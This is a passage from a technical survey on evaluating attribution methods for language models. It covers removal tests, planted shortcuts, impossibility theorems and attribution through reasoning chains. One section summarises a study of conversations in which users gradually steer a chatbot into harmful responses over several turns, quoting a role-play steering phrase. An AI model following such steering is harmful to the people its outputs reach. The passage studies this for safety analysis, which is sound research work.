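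$$\lvert \Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell \rvert \le \xi$$

The model's benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so a model trained for masked input can still be capable.

For input attribution, Steerling-8B uses Integrated Gradients with the mask token's embedding as the baseline. This fits the second condition better than all-zero embeddings do, but not completely. The model is trained on the two ends of the path, where a token is either hidden or visible, but not on the blends of the two embeddings in between. Replacing one token at a time with the mask would avoid this problem. The paper's four interpretability metrics all concern the model's internal concepts, so they do not test whether its input scores predict the effect of masking.

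### Methods that keep more text

Deletion tests use only the order of the scores. Soft-NC and Soft-NS, the measures that Zhao and Shan adapted for text generation, use the scores themselves as probabilities. In the version that Huang and Chan describe, the tester keeps each token's embedding $x_i$ with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero:

$$x'_i = b_i\,x_i, \qquad b_i \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(s_i)$$

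Let $D_{\text{keep}}$ be the distance between the model's original prediction and its prediction from this altered input. $D_{\text{remove}}$ is the same distance when the tester keeps each token with probability $1 - s_i$, and $D_0$ the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

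Higher is better for both. The flaw is that a method with larger scores keeps more text in the first test and removes more in the second, which improves both results. Huang and Chan show the effect on film reviews with Llama:

| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
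| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second because they kept the most words. To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a fixed value $\pi$:

$$\tilde{s}_i = s_i^{\alpha}, \qquad \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01 average 0.29. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.45. The order stays the same, but the expected number of tokens kept rises from 1.16 to 1.8. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. They call the new measures π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

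On the same film reviews, random scores fell from second place to last place on both Llama and Mistral, while value zeroing rose from last place to first or second, depending on the model. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, had the best average π-Soft-NC on both models and on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but no method led consistently on π-Soft-NS.

On one of the two smaller models, that lead comes entirely from BoolQ, where scores reach 2.4. Value zeroing and attention have higher averages over the other four datasets. Random scores also beat some attribution methods on π-Soft-NC, including gradient times input on two of the three models. In the curves, the attribution methods outperformed random scores mainly when $\pi$ was above 0.5. Either the models need much of the surrounding text to do the task at all, or the methods rank their top tokens in the wrong order. The correction also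 doesn't solve the problem of unnatural inputs, because the test still sets embeddings to zero.

### When the model answers from memory

A model may give the same answer after the tester removes all the evidence. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that this makes removal tests unsuitable for large language models, which can ignore the input and rely on what they learned in training. For example, models may still predict a sentiment when no sentiment-bearing words are left. The paper is about explanations that models write, but the argument applies equally to attribution scores.

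Herrewijnen and colleagues also mention an opposite reading, that an explanation is wrong if the answer stays the same without the words it identified as decisive. Under the removal standard, this is fair for the words as a group, unless other words in the text repeat the same evidence. An unchanged answer is therefore ambiguous, and the tester can narrow down the cause by withholding the whole text. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.80 with the text and 0.78 without it, the text hardly mattered and there is little for any ranking to explain. The denominator of Basu and Chakraborty's NSR is then only 0.02, so a change of 0.01 moves the result by 0.5. This is partly why they rely mainly on win rates.

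Herrewijnen and colleagues list other factors that can affect the result. Removing a single comma can change a model's answer, repeated runs can give different answers, and a model may refuse to respond to garbled text. Measuring the probability of a fixed answer avoids the variation from sampling. Comparing against the removal of random sets of tokens of equal size helps with sensitivity to small edits and with refusals, because random removal causes many of the same effects.

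### Tests that resemble the method

Leave-one-out gives its highest score to the token whose removal lowers the target most. If the test then removes one token in the same way and measures the same target, no other method can score higher. Huang and Chan similarly regard value zeroing as a theoretical upper bound for deletion tests that measure changes in probability. They counted changed labels instead, which weakens the advantage, but value zeroing still had the best average deletion score on Llama.

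ContextCite and AT2 have a similar advantage on the LDS, because both learn to predict the effects of random ablations. Other researchers go further and search directly for the token order that scores best on the deletion test. Grad-ELLM has a smaller advantage, because Huang and Chan chose its number of layers for each dataset and model by its results on the π-Soft measures.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry define influence as the effect of removal, so they intend their method to resemble the test. Someone deciding which passages to cut from a prompt needs a prediction of that effect. But a high score on a removal test doesn't show that the method would also do well if the tester replaced words instead of deleting them. A fairer comparison would tune each method with one kind of alteration and test it with another, or use inputs in which the tester has planted the evidence.

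## Do the scores find evidence that is known in advance?

Removal tests evaluate an attribution by altering the text and measuring how the model's output changes, so the result depends on how the text is altered. In another kind of test, the tester first makes sure that the model relies on particular tokens, then computes attribution scores on the intact text and checks whether those tokens rank at the top. The first step is the difficult one, because a model may not use a clue that someone has put in its input.

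### Planted shortcuts in text classifiers

Classifiers often learn shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training data but fail elsewhere. For example, models trained on film reviews can learn to look for ratings such as "3 out of 10" and ignore most of the review. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts to see which attribution methods would reveal them. They used new tokens that appeared nowhere in the original data, and three kinds of rule:

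- Single token: one special token means "positive" and another means "negative".
- Token in context: those tokens determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

They inserted the tokens at random positions in copies of real texts, labeled the copies by the rule and added them to the training data. They confirmed in two ways that the models used the shortcuts. On a test set where only the shortcut determined the label, every model trained on the mixed data was at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained on the original data alone were 50% accurate on the same texts, which is chance, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label.

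The table shows precision, the share of the shortcut tokens that a method ranked at the top. The single-token results are for short film reviews and count only the top-ranked token. The token-in-context results are for long film reviews and count the top two. The LSTM is a recurrent network, and BERT is an early transformer.

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context |
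|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients, placeholder baseline | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

Gradient times input found single-token shortcuts perfectly in the LSTM but missed most of the shortcut tokens in BERT. The gradient norm was the best method for BERT on all three datasets, with a precision of 0.87 or higher for every kind of shortcut. In the LSTM, it usually found only one of the two tokens in a two-token shortcut. A method that found a simple shortcut could still fail on a harder one in the same model.

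Some implementation details also affected the results. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the dimensions of the gradient instead of taking its length, precision on BERT fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. They think this explains why another team, which had also averaged, found single-token shortcuts only 12–13% of the time. For Integrated Gradients, the choice of baseline made a large difference on BERT, but increasing the number of points on the path from 100 to 1,000 changed little.

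These results are now mainly of historical interest. They come from one training run per model, on English text and two-label tasks, and current chat models use neither type of architecture. The design is still valuable because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, it establishes what the model relied on, which human-marked evidence cannot do.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for, but a developer checking a new model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one experiment, a model estimated age from hand X-rays, and every training image of a child before puberty had a hospital tag. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

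To confirm that a model used the tag, the researchers added it to images that the model had placed in other age groups. The researchers counted the model as relying on the tag if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the group linked with it. For comparison, they trained normal models, whose predictions switched less than 10% of the time.

They then compared attribution maps using a measure of visual similarity, where 1 means identical. When an image contained the tag, maps from the model that relied on the tag resembled a map of the tag alone, with scores of 0.47 to 0.88 depending on the task and method. All the methods performed poorly with the blurred background.

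The maps also highlighted the tag for models that ignored it. With plain gradients on a dog-breed recognition task, the maps' similarity to the tag was 0.76 for the normal model and 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag. A developer could not have told the two models apart by looking for a highlighted tag.

Maps of images without the tag were even less helpful, because attribution scores only what is in the input and so cannot point to a missing tag. Adebayo and colleagues did find that the two models' maps of these images differed, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods, but a developer with only one model has no second set of maps to compare. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unsuspected shortcuts.

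Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a model that relied on a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Warning people about possible shortcuts did not lower the SmoothGrad rating further. People rejected the model only when they had been warned and were shown the results of a method that tests for a concept the user names.

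The experiments used images, but the same limit applies to text because attribution can score only what is in the input. Someone who inspects only reviews without a numerical rating will not discover that a model depends on ratings. Attribution is better suited to confirming that a model uses a suspected clue, with inputs that contain it.

### Evidence in conversations that turn unsafe

Planting a shortcut through training changes the model. For an existing model, researchers can instead find the evidence by experiment. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) does this for conversations in which a user gradually leads a chatbot to a harmful response over several turns.

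They replaced one user turn, or a span of words within it, with neutral text such as "the general topic being discussed". The chatbot then regenerated its responses with the user's other turns unchanged, and a second model rated how unsafe the result was from 0 to 1. If the rating fell by at least 0.40, the replaced text counted as strong evidence. If it changed by less than 0.15, the text served as a counterexample.

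Subramanian and colleagues then computed Integrated Gradients and gradient times input on the models that had written the responses, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B. The target was the average log-probability of the tokens in the first unsafe response. They compared both methods with a probe, a separate model they had trained to find evidence:

| Method | Spans: AUROC | Turns: average precision | Turns: top-ranked turn is evidence |
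|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 94.4% | 91.5% | 83.5% |
| Gradient times input | 51.7% | 83.1% | 71.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.3% | 76.0% | 49.5% |

AUROC is the chance that a character from an evidence span ranks above a character from a counterexample, so 50% is no better than guessing. The gradient methods could hardly distinguish evidence spans from other text, although gradient times input was fairly good at finding the right turn.

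Subramanian and colleagues explain that gradients measure how the response's likelihood changes with tiny changes to the input, while their evidence labels come from replacing whole spans and generating new responses. Gradients and labels can differ if an effect is spread over many words or if the likelihood is flat around the real input. For example, the phrase "stay in character, as we agreed" may matter a lot even if no single word in it does.

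The gradient methods also hold the chatbot's earlier responses fixed, so they miss any influence that passes through those responses, while the experiment generates them again. In addition, the gradient methods explain the prediction of the original words, but a new response can be worded differently and be just as harmful. The results therefore show that these scores did not predict the effect of replacing a span and replaying the conversation, but the scores may still correctly describe how the model predicted the original words.

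The comparison with the probe is also uneven, because the probe was trained on hundreds of conversations labelled by the same procedure as the test set, while the gradient methods had no training. The probe's only input is the conversation, without the chatbot's internal values, so it learns what evidence usually looks like in such conversations. AT2, which is also trained on ablations but uses the chatbot's own attention, would be a fairer comparison.

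The probe did find text that influenced the unsafe responses. When Subramanian and colleagues deleted the 15% of the user's words that it ranked highest and replayed the conversations, 84.3% of the unsafe final responses became safe, compared with 49.5% when they deleted words at random. However, the probe also marked evidence in 42% of 587 harmless conversations designed to sound risky.

ContextCite did much better at finding planted instructions, but that task was easier because the evidence was in one place and the method scores text by removing it (ablation). Gradient methods might also do better on such a task, so the two results do not prove that ablation is better.

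### Correct paths through a puzzle

In some tasks, the problem's structure determines which evidence a correct answer needs. ProsQA, for example, is a set of logic puzzles with invented words. A puzzle might state that Bob is a yerpus and that every yerpus is a zumpus, then ask whether Bob is a zumpus or a lempus. A chain of facts leads to the correct option, and the remaining facts are distractors.

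Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, fine-tuned a 355-million-parameter diffusion model on these puzzles. They applied Integrated Gradients to the vectors inside the model at several layers and rounds of generation, using a masked prompt as the baseline. For each prompt token $i$, they subtracted its score for the wrong answer $y^-$ from its score for the correct answer $y^+$:

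$$d_i = s_i(y^+) - s_i(y^-)$$

A positive $d_i$ means that the token favours the correct answer. They then calculated how much of this support came from the correct chain:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{chain}} \max(d_i, 0)}{\sum_{i \in \text{facts}} \max(d_i, 0)}$$

If the chain contains 40% of the tokens in the facts, a method that scores tokens at random should get a precision of about 0.40. When the model answered correctly, precision was 0.150 above chance on average. For randomly chosen sets of facts of the same size, it was 0.020 below chance.

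When the model answered wrongly, precision was still 0.138 above chance, not significantly different from when it answered correctly. The facts in the correct chain therefore favoured the correct answer even though the model had given the other one. The scores also concentrated on the facts that the model cited in its written reasoning. Where the cited chain differed from the correct one, the scores did not clearly favour either. Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the model found the right facts but used them incorrectly.

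The scores may instead reflect the structure of the puzzle. A solver needs the correct chain, but the experiment did not establish that this model relied on it. The two answers differ only in the name of the option, and the last fact in the correct chain contains the correct name. This fact could therefore score highly even if the model only matched names, and support did increase along the chain towards it. Changing a fact near the start of the chain and checking whether the answer changed would help to show whether the model used the chain or matched names. Aswal and Hudelot describe the scores as hypotheses that need such tests.

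The evidence on errors is also limited. There were fewer than 70 wrong answers, and Aswal and Hudelot excluded about 30% of all answers for naming the wrong subject or an option not among those offered.

These results are compatible with the near-chance results on conversations, even though both studies used forms of Integrated Gradients, because the tests were different. The ProsQA test measured only whether the scores favoured the correct chain on average, while the conversation test measured whether they predicted the effects of actual replacements.

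### Maps that help a student model

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) judge attribution methods by whether their scores help another model produce the same translation as the original model. They reason that the scores should help if the method captures how the original model translates. This test doesn't require deciding in advance which words are the evidence.

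They took a trained translation model, the teacher, and used Inseq to compute a map of how much each source word contributed to each word of the translation. They then trained a new model, the student, with these maps built into its attention. At test time, the student received a source sentence and its map and had to translate the sentence.

The table shows BLEU scores for French-to-English translation, which measure word overlap with the correct translation. The student multiplied its attention scores by the map, which worked best of the four ways of combining them. In the last column, the student had to reproduce the teacher's translation instead of a human one.

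| Map | Human translation | Teacher's translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 53.4 |
| Attention | 55.8 | 82.9 |
| Value zeroing | 54.1 | 83.0 |
| Gradient times activation, last encoder layer | 42.1 | 76.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.1 | 75.8 |
| Gradient norm | 37.9 | 73.4 |
| Gradient times input | 37.6 | 62.2 |
| GradientSHAP | 33.5 | 58.7 |

Attention and value zeroing also performed best for German and Arabic. Random maps lowered the score by two to three points, so the gains came from information in the maps rather than the change to the architecture.

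Much of that information is probably about the answer. The teacher's map has a column for every token of the translation that the student must produce, so it can reveal how long the translation is and which source word matters at each position. A map that reveals more of the translation will help the student more, whether or not it is faithful to the teacher. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that the maps depend on the target translation, and use the scores only to compare methods.

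It is also puzzling that the gains came from adding the maps to the student's encoder, where attention links source words to each other. In cross-attention, the maps rarely helped and often did harm, although they should fit better there because both the maps and cross-attention link source words to target words. For Arabic, replacing the cross-attention scores with the map lowered BLEU by 26 to 27 points with six of the eight methods. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that a fixed map misleads the student as soon as the student generates a different word from the one in the map.

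They also trained another transformer to predict the maps from the source and the translation. The better this transformer reproduced a method's three highest-scored source words for each target word, the more that method had helped the student, with correlations of about 0.88 to 0.97. The test therefore favours maps that a transformer can easily produce, and a faithful map with an irregular pattern could do badly. Attention maps were the easiest to produce.

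### From known evidence to natural text

Nobody knows in advance which tokens a model uses in natural text, so Rezaee and colleagues consider the evaluation of attribution for open-ended text inherently ill-posed. A method that fails to find a planted token the model certainly used is a poor choice for that model. Finding the token is weaker evidence that the method is good, because planted tokens are unusually easy to find. In the classifier study, the planted tokens alone determined the label, while evidence in ordinary text may be repeated, be spread over several sentences or duplicate what the model learned in training.

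Invented facts are a more realistic kind of planted evidence. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a benchmark that fine-tunes language models on invented facts absent from their original training data, so only the documents defining a fact can have taught it. The benchmark tests attribution to training documents, not to the prompt. In its token-level scores, the decisive evidence in a document was often just a few tokens, which standard methods diluted by averaging over the whole text. Using log-odds instead of log-probability as the target made those tokens stand out, because it avoids gradients that vanish when the model is confident in its prediction.

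A tester can apply the same idea to a prompt without training a model. The tester could write that an invented person lives in Oslo, ask where the person lives, then change "Oslo" to "Bergen" and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the model relied on the city's name, and a good attribution method should rank that name highly. Harder versions could state the fact twice, or split it between two sentences, as in "Ben lives with Ana" and "Ana lives in Oslo". These versions seem worth including because, in the classifier tests, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM but only about a third of the tokens in one of the two-token tests.

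## What do mathematical impossibility results rule out?

A mathematical proof can show that every attribution method with certain properties must fail on some models, regardless of implementation, while an experiment can show only that a method fails on the models and texts tested. One such proof concerns predicting how a model responds when its input changes, and another concerns ranking features in a way that stays the same when the model is retrained. Both proofs are correct, but their assumptions only partly fit language models.

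### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models each take a single number $x$ as input, with a baseline of 0. Model A returns $x$ itself. Model B's output rises linearly to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$, then falls linearly, passing through 1 at $x = 1$.

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 (real input) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

With only one input, a complete method must assign $x$ the whole change in output, which is 1 in both models. For Model B, Integrated Gradients gets this score by averaging a slope of 3 over the first half of the path and −1 over the second. But raising $x$ slightly above 1 raises the output of Model A and lowers that of Model B, so someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether the output will rise or fall.

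### The theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that the problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that when a model's output is a sum of parts that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own part alone.

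Suppose a user wants to know whether a model behaves in a certain way near the input, for instance whether raising a feature raises the output. The user looks at the scores and applies some rule to decide. The rule's sensitivity, Sens, is its chance of detecting the behaviour when the model has it. Its specificity, Spec, is its chance of correctly reporting that the behaviour is absent. Both refer to the models on which the rule does worst. If the class of possible models is rich enough, then for every rule

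$$\mathrm{Spec} \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}$$

A user who ignores the scores and guesses "yes" with probability $p$ does equally well, with sensitivity $p$ and specificity $1 - p$. In the example, a rule that answers "yes" with probability 0.7 after seeing a score of 1 is right 70% of the time for Model A and 30% of the time for Model B.

The proof builds a model to order. Pick any behaviour near the real input $x$ and any list of scores $s_j$. For each feature, draw a curve $f_j$ that has the desired shape near $x_j$, then bend it further away so that at the baseline $x'_j$

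$$f_j(x'_j) = f_j(x_j) - s_j$$

Let the model be the sum of these curves. By linearity, each score depends only on its own curve, and by completeness it must equal $s_j$. The same scores are therefore compatible with any behaviour near the input. "Rich enough" means the class contains such bent curves, a condition neural networks easily satisfy.

Switching to another complete and linear method doesn't help. When a model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, all such methods give the same scores if they use the same baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows more generally that methods satisfying the usual axioms, which also include a score of zero for features with no effect, tend to produce similar attributions. Integrated Gradients and SHAP may therefore agree because they share these axioms.

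Processing the scores doesn't help either, because the theorem covers any rule for interpreting them. Dropping the signs, keeping only the top ten, or taking the length of a token's vector of Integrated Gradients scores cannot add information.

### The worst case and the usual case

Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to worry that attribution methods may also fail on trained models, not just on models built to defeat them. They prove that, for one simple class of models, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. In their experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, methods covered by the theorem often did little better than guessing.

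Those datasets contained no text, and results for language models depend on the task. For example, Nguyen's Integrated Gradients rankings for OLMoE usually beat random orderings in removal tests. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out inferring from completeness and linearity alone that scores will predict a model's behaviour. Evidence that they do has to come from testing the method on the model and task in question.

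### Do the conditions hold for tokens?

The proof depends on being able to change the model's output somewhere between the real input and the baseline, or at the baseline itself, without changing the behaviour of interest. This is not possible when a sentence can only be present or absent. If the context is a single sentence and the baseline is an empty context, a complete method gives the sentence a score exactly equal to the effect of deleting it.

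A similar problem arises with discrete inputs. Shapley values are complete and linear, and in the earlier example they were the same for two redundant sentences as for two that were both necessary for the output. The model can therefore respond in opposite ways to deleting a sentence even when the scores are identical.

Attribution scores constrain the effect of replacing words even less, because each position can hold any token in the vocabulary. Suppose the context says that Ben lives in Oslo and the question is which country he lives in. "Oslo" may get a high score against a placeholder because the placeholder removes the evidence for "Norway". Replacing "Oslo" with "Bergen" should leave the answer unchanged, while replacing it with "Porto" should change the answer to "Portugal". The score compares "Oslo" only with the placeholder, so it cannot predict either result.

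Integrated Gradients works on embeddings, which are continuous, so it fits the theorem's setting more closely. But behaviour near the input then means the model's response to a small change in an embedding, and the changed vector usually doesn't correspond to any token. A user who wants to know the effect of editing the text needs to know how the model responds to larger changes.

### Methods outside the theorem

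Many attribution methods for language models are not complete, including gradient norms, raw attention weights and leave-one-out. Even Integrated Gradients loses completeness on mixture-of-experts models. The theorem does not strictly apply in these cases, but incompleteness is no reason to trust the scores more.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method that by design lacks both completeness and linearity. It learns scores for a language model's internal components and uses them to decide how much of each component to keep under a fixed budget. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the amounts kept, so the sum of the scores is arbitrary and can't be made to match the change in output. If there is only one component, the budget alone determines how much of it to keep, so its score stays at its starting value of 0. If the method were linear, every component in any additive model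 would then have to score 0.

The theorem also does not cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME. The gradient at $x = 1$ is 1 for Model A and −1 for Model B, so it correctly predicts how a small increase in $x$ changes each model's output. However, if a third model's output rose until $x = 1.01$ and then fell steeply, its gradient at 1 would be positive even though raising $x$ to 1.1 would lower the output. A method the theorem does not cover may therefore still fail, and gradients often did in the tests on text.

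### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model on the inputs needed to complete it. To learn whether raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 raises the output, a user can compare the model's outputs at those two values. This takes two model calls and distinguishes Model A from Model B, which no analysis of their completeness-based scores can do.

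Answering questions about a whole neighbourhood of inputs takes more queries. The user draws many altered inputs, runs the model on each and checks how often the behaviour occurs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for this procedure, but it requires about 20,000 queries with 10 features, and more as features are added. Such a guarantee would be impractical for a prompt of 2,000 tokens.

Narrower questions take far fewer model calls to answer. Checking whether a particular sentence affects the probability of an answer takes two calls, one with the sentence and one without it. To estimate how often an answer stays the same under random deletions of a chosen kind, about 740 deletions are enough, regardless of the prompt's length. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate will be within 5 percentage points of the true share with 95% confidence.

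Leave-one-out already queries the model directly about the effect of deleting one unit. ContextCite also queries the model directly, but its linear summary can hide interactions between sentences. However, direct querying requires the user to know what to ask. It can establish whether a suspected sentence mattered, but a user with a long document and no particular sentence in mind must first search for candidates.

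### Rankings that survive retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study a different problem. Retraining a model on the same data with a new random seed can change which feature ranks first. They work mainly with decision-tree models on tables of data, where features are often collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. They show that no ranking of such features can have all of these properties:

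- Faithful: the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair of features, with no ties.

"Complete" does not have its usual meaning here, that the scores sum to the change in output. Faithfulness is judged only against the scores, so a ranking could be faithful in this sense even if the scores misrepresent what the model relied on.

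The proof assumes that for two collinear features, $j$ and $k$, one trained model gives $j$ the higher score and another gives it to $k$. The contradiction takes four steps:

1. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say $j$.
2. A stable ranking must also put $j$ first for the second model.
3. The second model scores $k$ higher, so a faithful ranking must put $k$ first.
4. The ranking cannot do both.

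Caraker and colleagues checked the argument in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. This core result requires only that the two models disagree. Some of the project's 305 checked theorems and lemmas also depend on assumptions about how tree models train, and the check exposed two contradictions in the original assumptions.

The core result of Caraker and colleagues is certain but elementary. They acknowledge that a fixed ranking obviously cannot agree with models that disagree with each other. They also describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that an attribution method cannot be both complete and linear, which is wrong, since Integrated Gradients is both.

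The result's practical importance depends on how often retraining changes the ranking of features. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 tree models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one correlated pair of features had a flip rate above 10%, meaning that more than a tenth of the models ordered the pair differently from the rest. In a breast cancer dataset, two tumour-cell measurements with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%.

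Two correlated features are equally likely to rank in either order only when they are also about equally important. In a set of loan records, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age mattered about three times as much.

### Averaging over many models

The proposed remedy, DASH, allows ties instead of ranking every pair of features. It trains many models with different seeds, averages each feature's importance over them, and treats two features as tied if a statistical test finds no clear difference. On artificial data, averaging 25 models cut the flip rate from 16–19% to 3–4%.

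The flip rate for the difficult breast cancer pair fell more slowly, from 45% for single models to 30% for averages of 25 and zero for averages of 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50 models. If they drew each group without repeats, every group of 50 contained the same models and gave the same average. According to their formula, reducing the rate for this pair to 5% requires averaging about 120 models.

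### What retraining means for a language model

Text often contains redundant evidence, so two models could plausibly rely on different parts of it. If a context contains both "Ben lives in Oslo" and "Ben's flat is in Oslo", one model might rely on the first sentence and a retrained copy on the second. No single ranking of the two sentences by importance would match both models.

Caraker and colleagues looked for such disagreements in DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019. They scored each token by the average attention it received in ten test sentences, then compared how neighbouring tokens ranked across versions of the model. When they added random noise to the attention weights, 88% of pairs had a flip rate above 10%. Across five versions fine-tuned to classify film reviews, 14.5% of pairs did, whether training took one pass through the data or three.

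The second figure is more relevant, because the noise changed the weights roughly twenty times as much as fine-tuning did. It is still a rough estimate, because with five models, one that differs from the rest is enough to put a pair above 10%. The scores also measure attention in general, not the contribution to a chosen output. Caraker and colleagues call the result preliminary and do not claim to have extended the theorem to transformers.

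Another test used 50 tree models trained to classify newsgroup posts from word counts. Only two pairs of words had a flip rate above 10% when importance was averaged over all posts, but for individual posts the highest-ranked word was unstable 60% of the time. Attribution for language models usually concerns a single text, so a stable average over many texts would be weak evidence that any one explanation is stable.

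These results do not rule out explaining a fixed model. Someone who asks why a deployed model answered "Oslo" needs a ranking that is faithful to that model, and the theorem allows such a ranking to order every pair of tokens. Stability matters when a developer replaces the model and expects old explanations to remain valid, or when a researcher wants to draw conclusions about a task from one model's scores. Chlenski and colleagues measured low agreement between language models, which is a practical reason for caution in both cases.

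DASH is also hard to apply to large language models, because few people can afford to train one from scratch 25 times. Averaging over fine-tuned copies is feasible, but the copies all start from the same pretrained weights and may share a tendency to rely on some tokens over others. Either average would describe what models trained in this way tend to rely on, which could differ from what the deployed model used. For redundant sentences, reporting a tie takes less computation and can be more informative. A user can delete the two Oslo sentences separately and then together. If only the joint deletion changes the answer, the user can report them as one piece of evidence.

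## Can attribution follow evidence through long reasoning and many turns?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes for thousands of tokens. The answer then depends mostly on the reasoning, which depends on the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains "Ben lives with Ana" and "Ana lives in Oslo", and the model writes "So Ben lives in Oslo" before it answers "Oslo". A method that scores all the earlier text for its direct effect on the answer gives most of the credit to the model's own sentence. Scoring only the prompt avoids the self-attribution fallacy but still holds the reasoning fixed, so it misses the prompt's effect through the reasoning.

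Attribution gets harder as reasoning gets longer. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu et al., 2026) tested Qwen3 8B on following a value through a chain of variable assignments. As the reasoning got longer, the reasoning's share of the attribution score rose from about 80% to over 90%. The proportion of decisive prompt tokens that ranked in the highest-scored tenth of the prompt fell from 26% to below 10% when the model reasoned first. This pilot used a single prompt, but the later methods all start from the same observation.

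### Adding up the paths

The remedy is to score each step of the reasoning against everything before it, then follow the scores back to the prompt. In this invented example, each row shows how much a piece of text owes to each earlier piece:

| Text | "Ben lives with Ana" | "Ana lives in Oslo" | Question | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: "Ben's home is Ana's home" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | | |
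| Step 2: "So Ben lives in Oslo" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | |
| Answer: "Oslo" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Direct attribution gives "Ben lives with Ana" a score of zero for the answer. But that sentence is connected to the answer through both steps, and multiplying the shares along this path gives it 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. "Ana lives in Oslo" gets 0.1 directly and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 through step 2, for a total of 0.42. The question gets the remaining 0.26.

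If the matrix $A$ holds the shares, $A^2$ holds the totals for all paths with two links, $A^3$ for those with three, and so on. The total influence is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum ends by itself because later text can't influence earlier text.

Walker and Ewetz call this approach CAGE in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. Any attribution method can supply the scores. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so each row sums to 1. It usually works with whole sentences to save time.

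Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with five attribution methods. In one test, they mixed filler ("Unrelated sentence.") into maths problems and measured the percentage of real sentences that received a roughly equal share of the score. On Llama 3 8B, CAGE raised this from 26% to 44% with leave-one-out but lowered it from 16% to 15% with Integrated Gradients. The test favours methods that spread their scores evenly, and nobody checked that the model had used every sentence, so it measures plausibility. In deletion tests, CAGE beat direct attribution in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 11–16% depending on the models and datasets. Some of the gains were tiny, such as an area under the deletion curve of 0.184 instead of 0.185.

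### Tracing thousands of tokens

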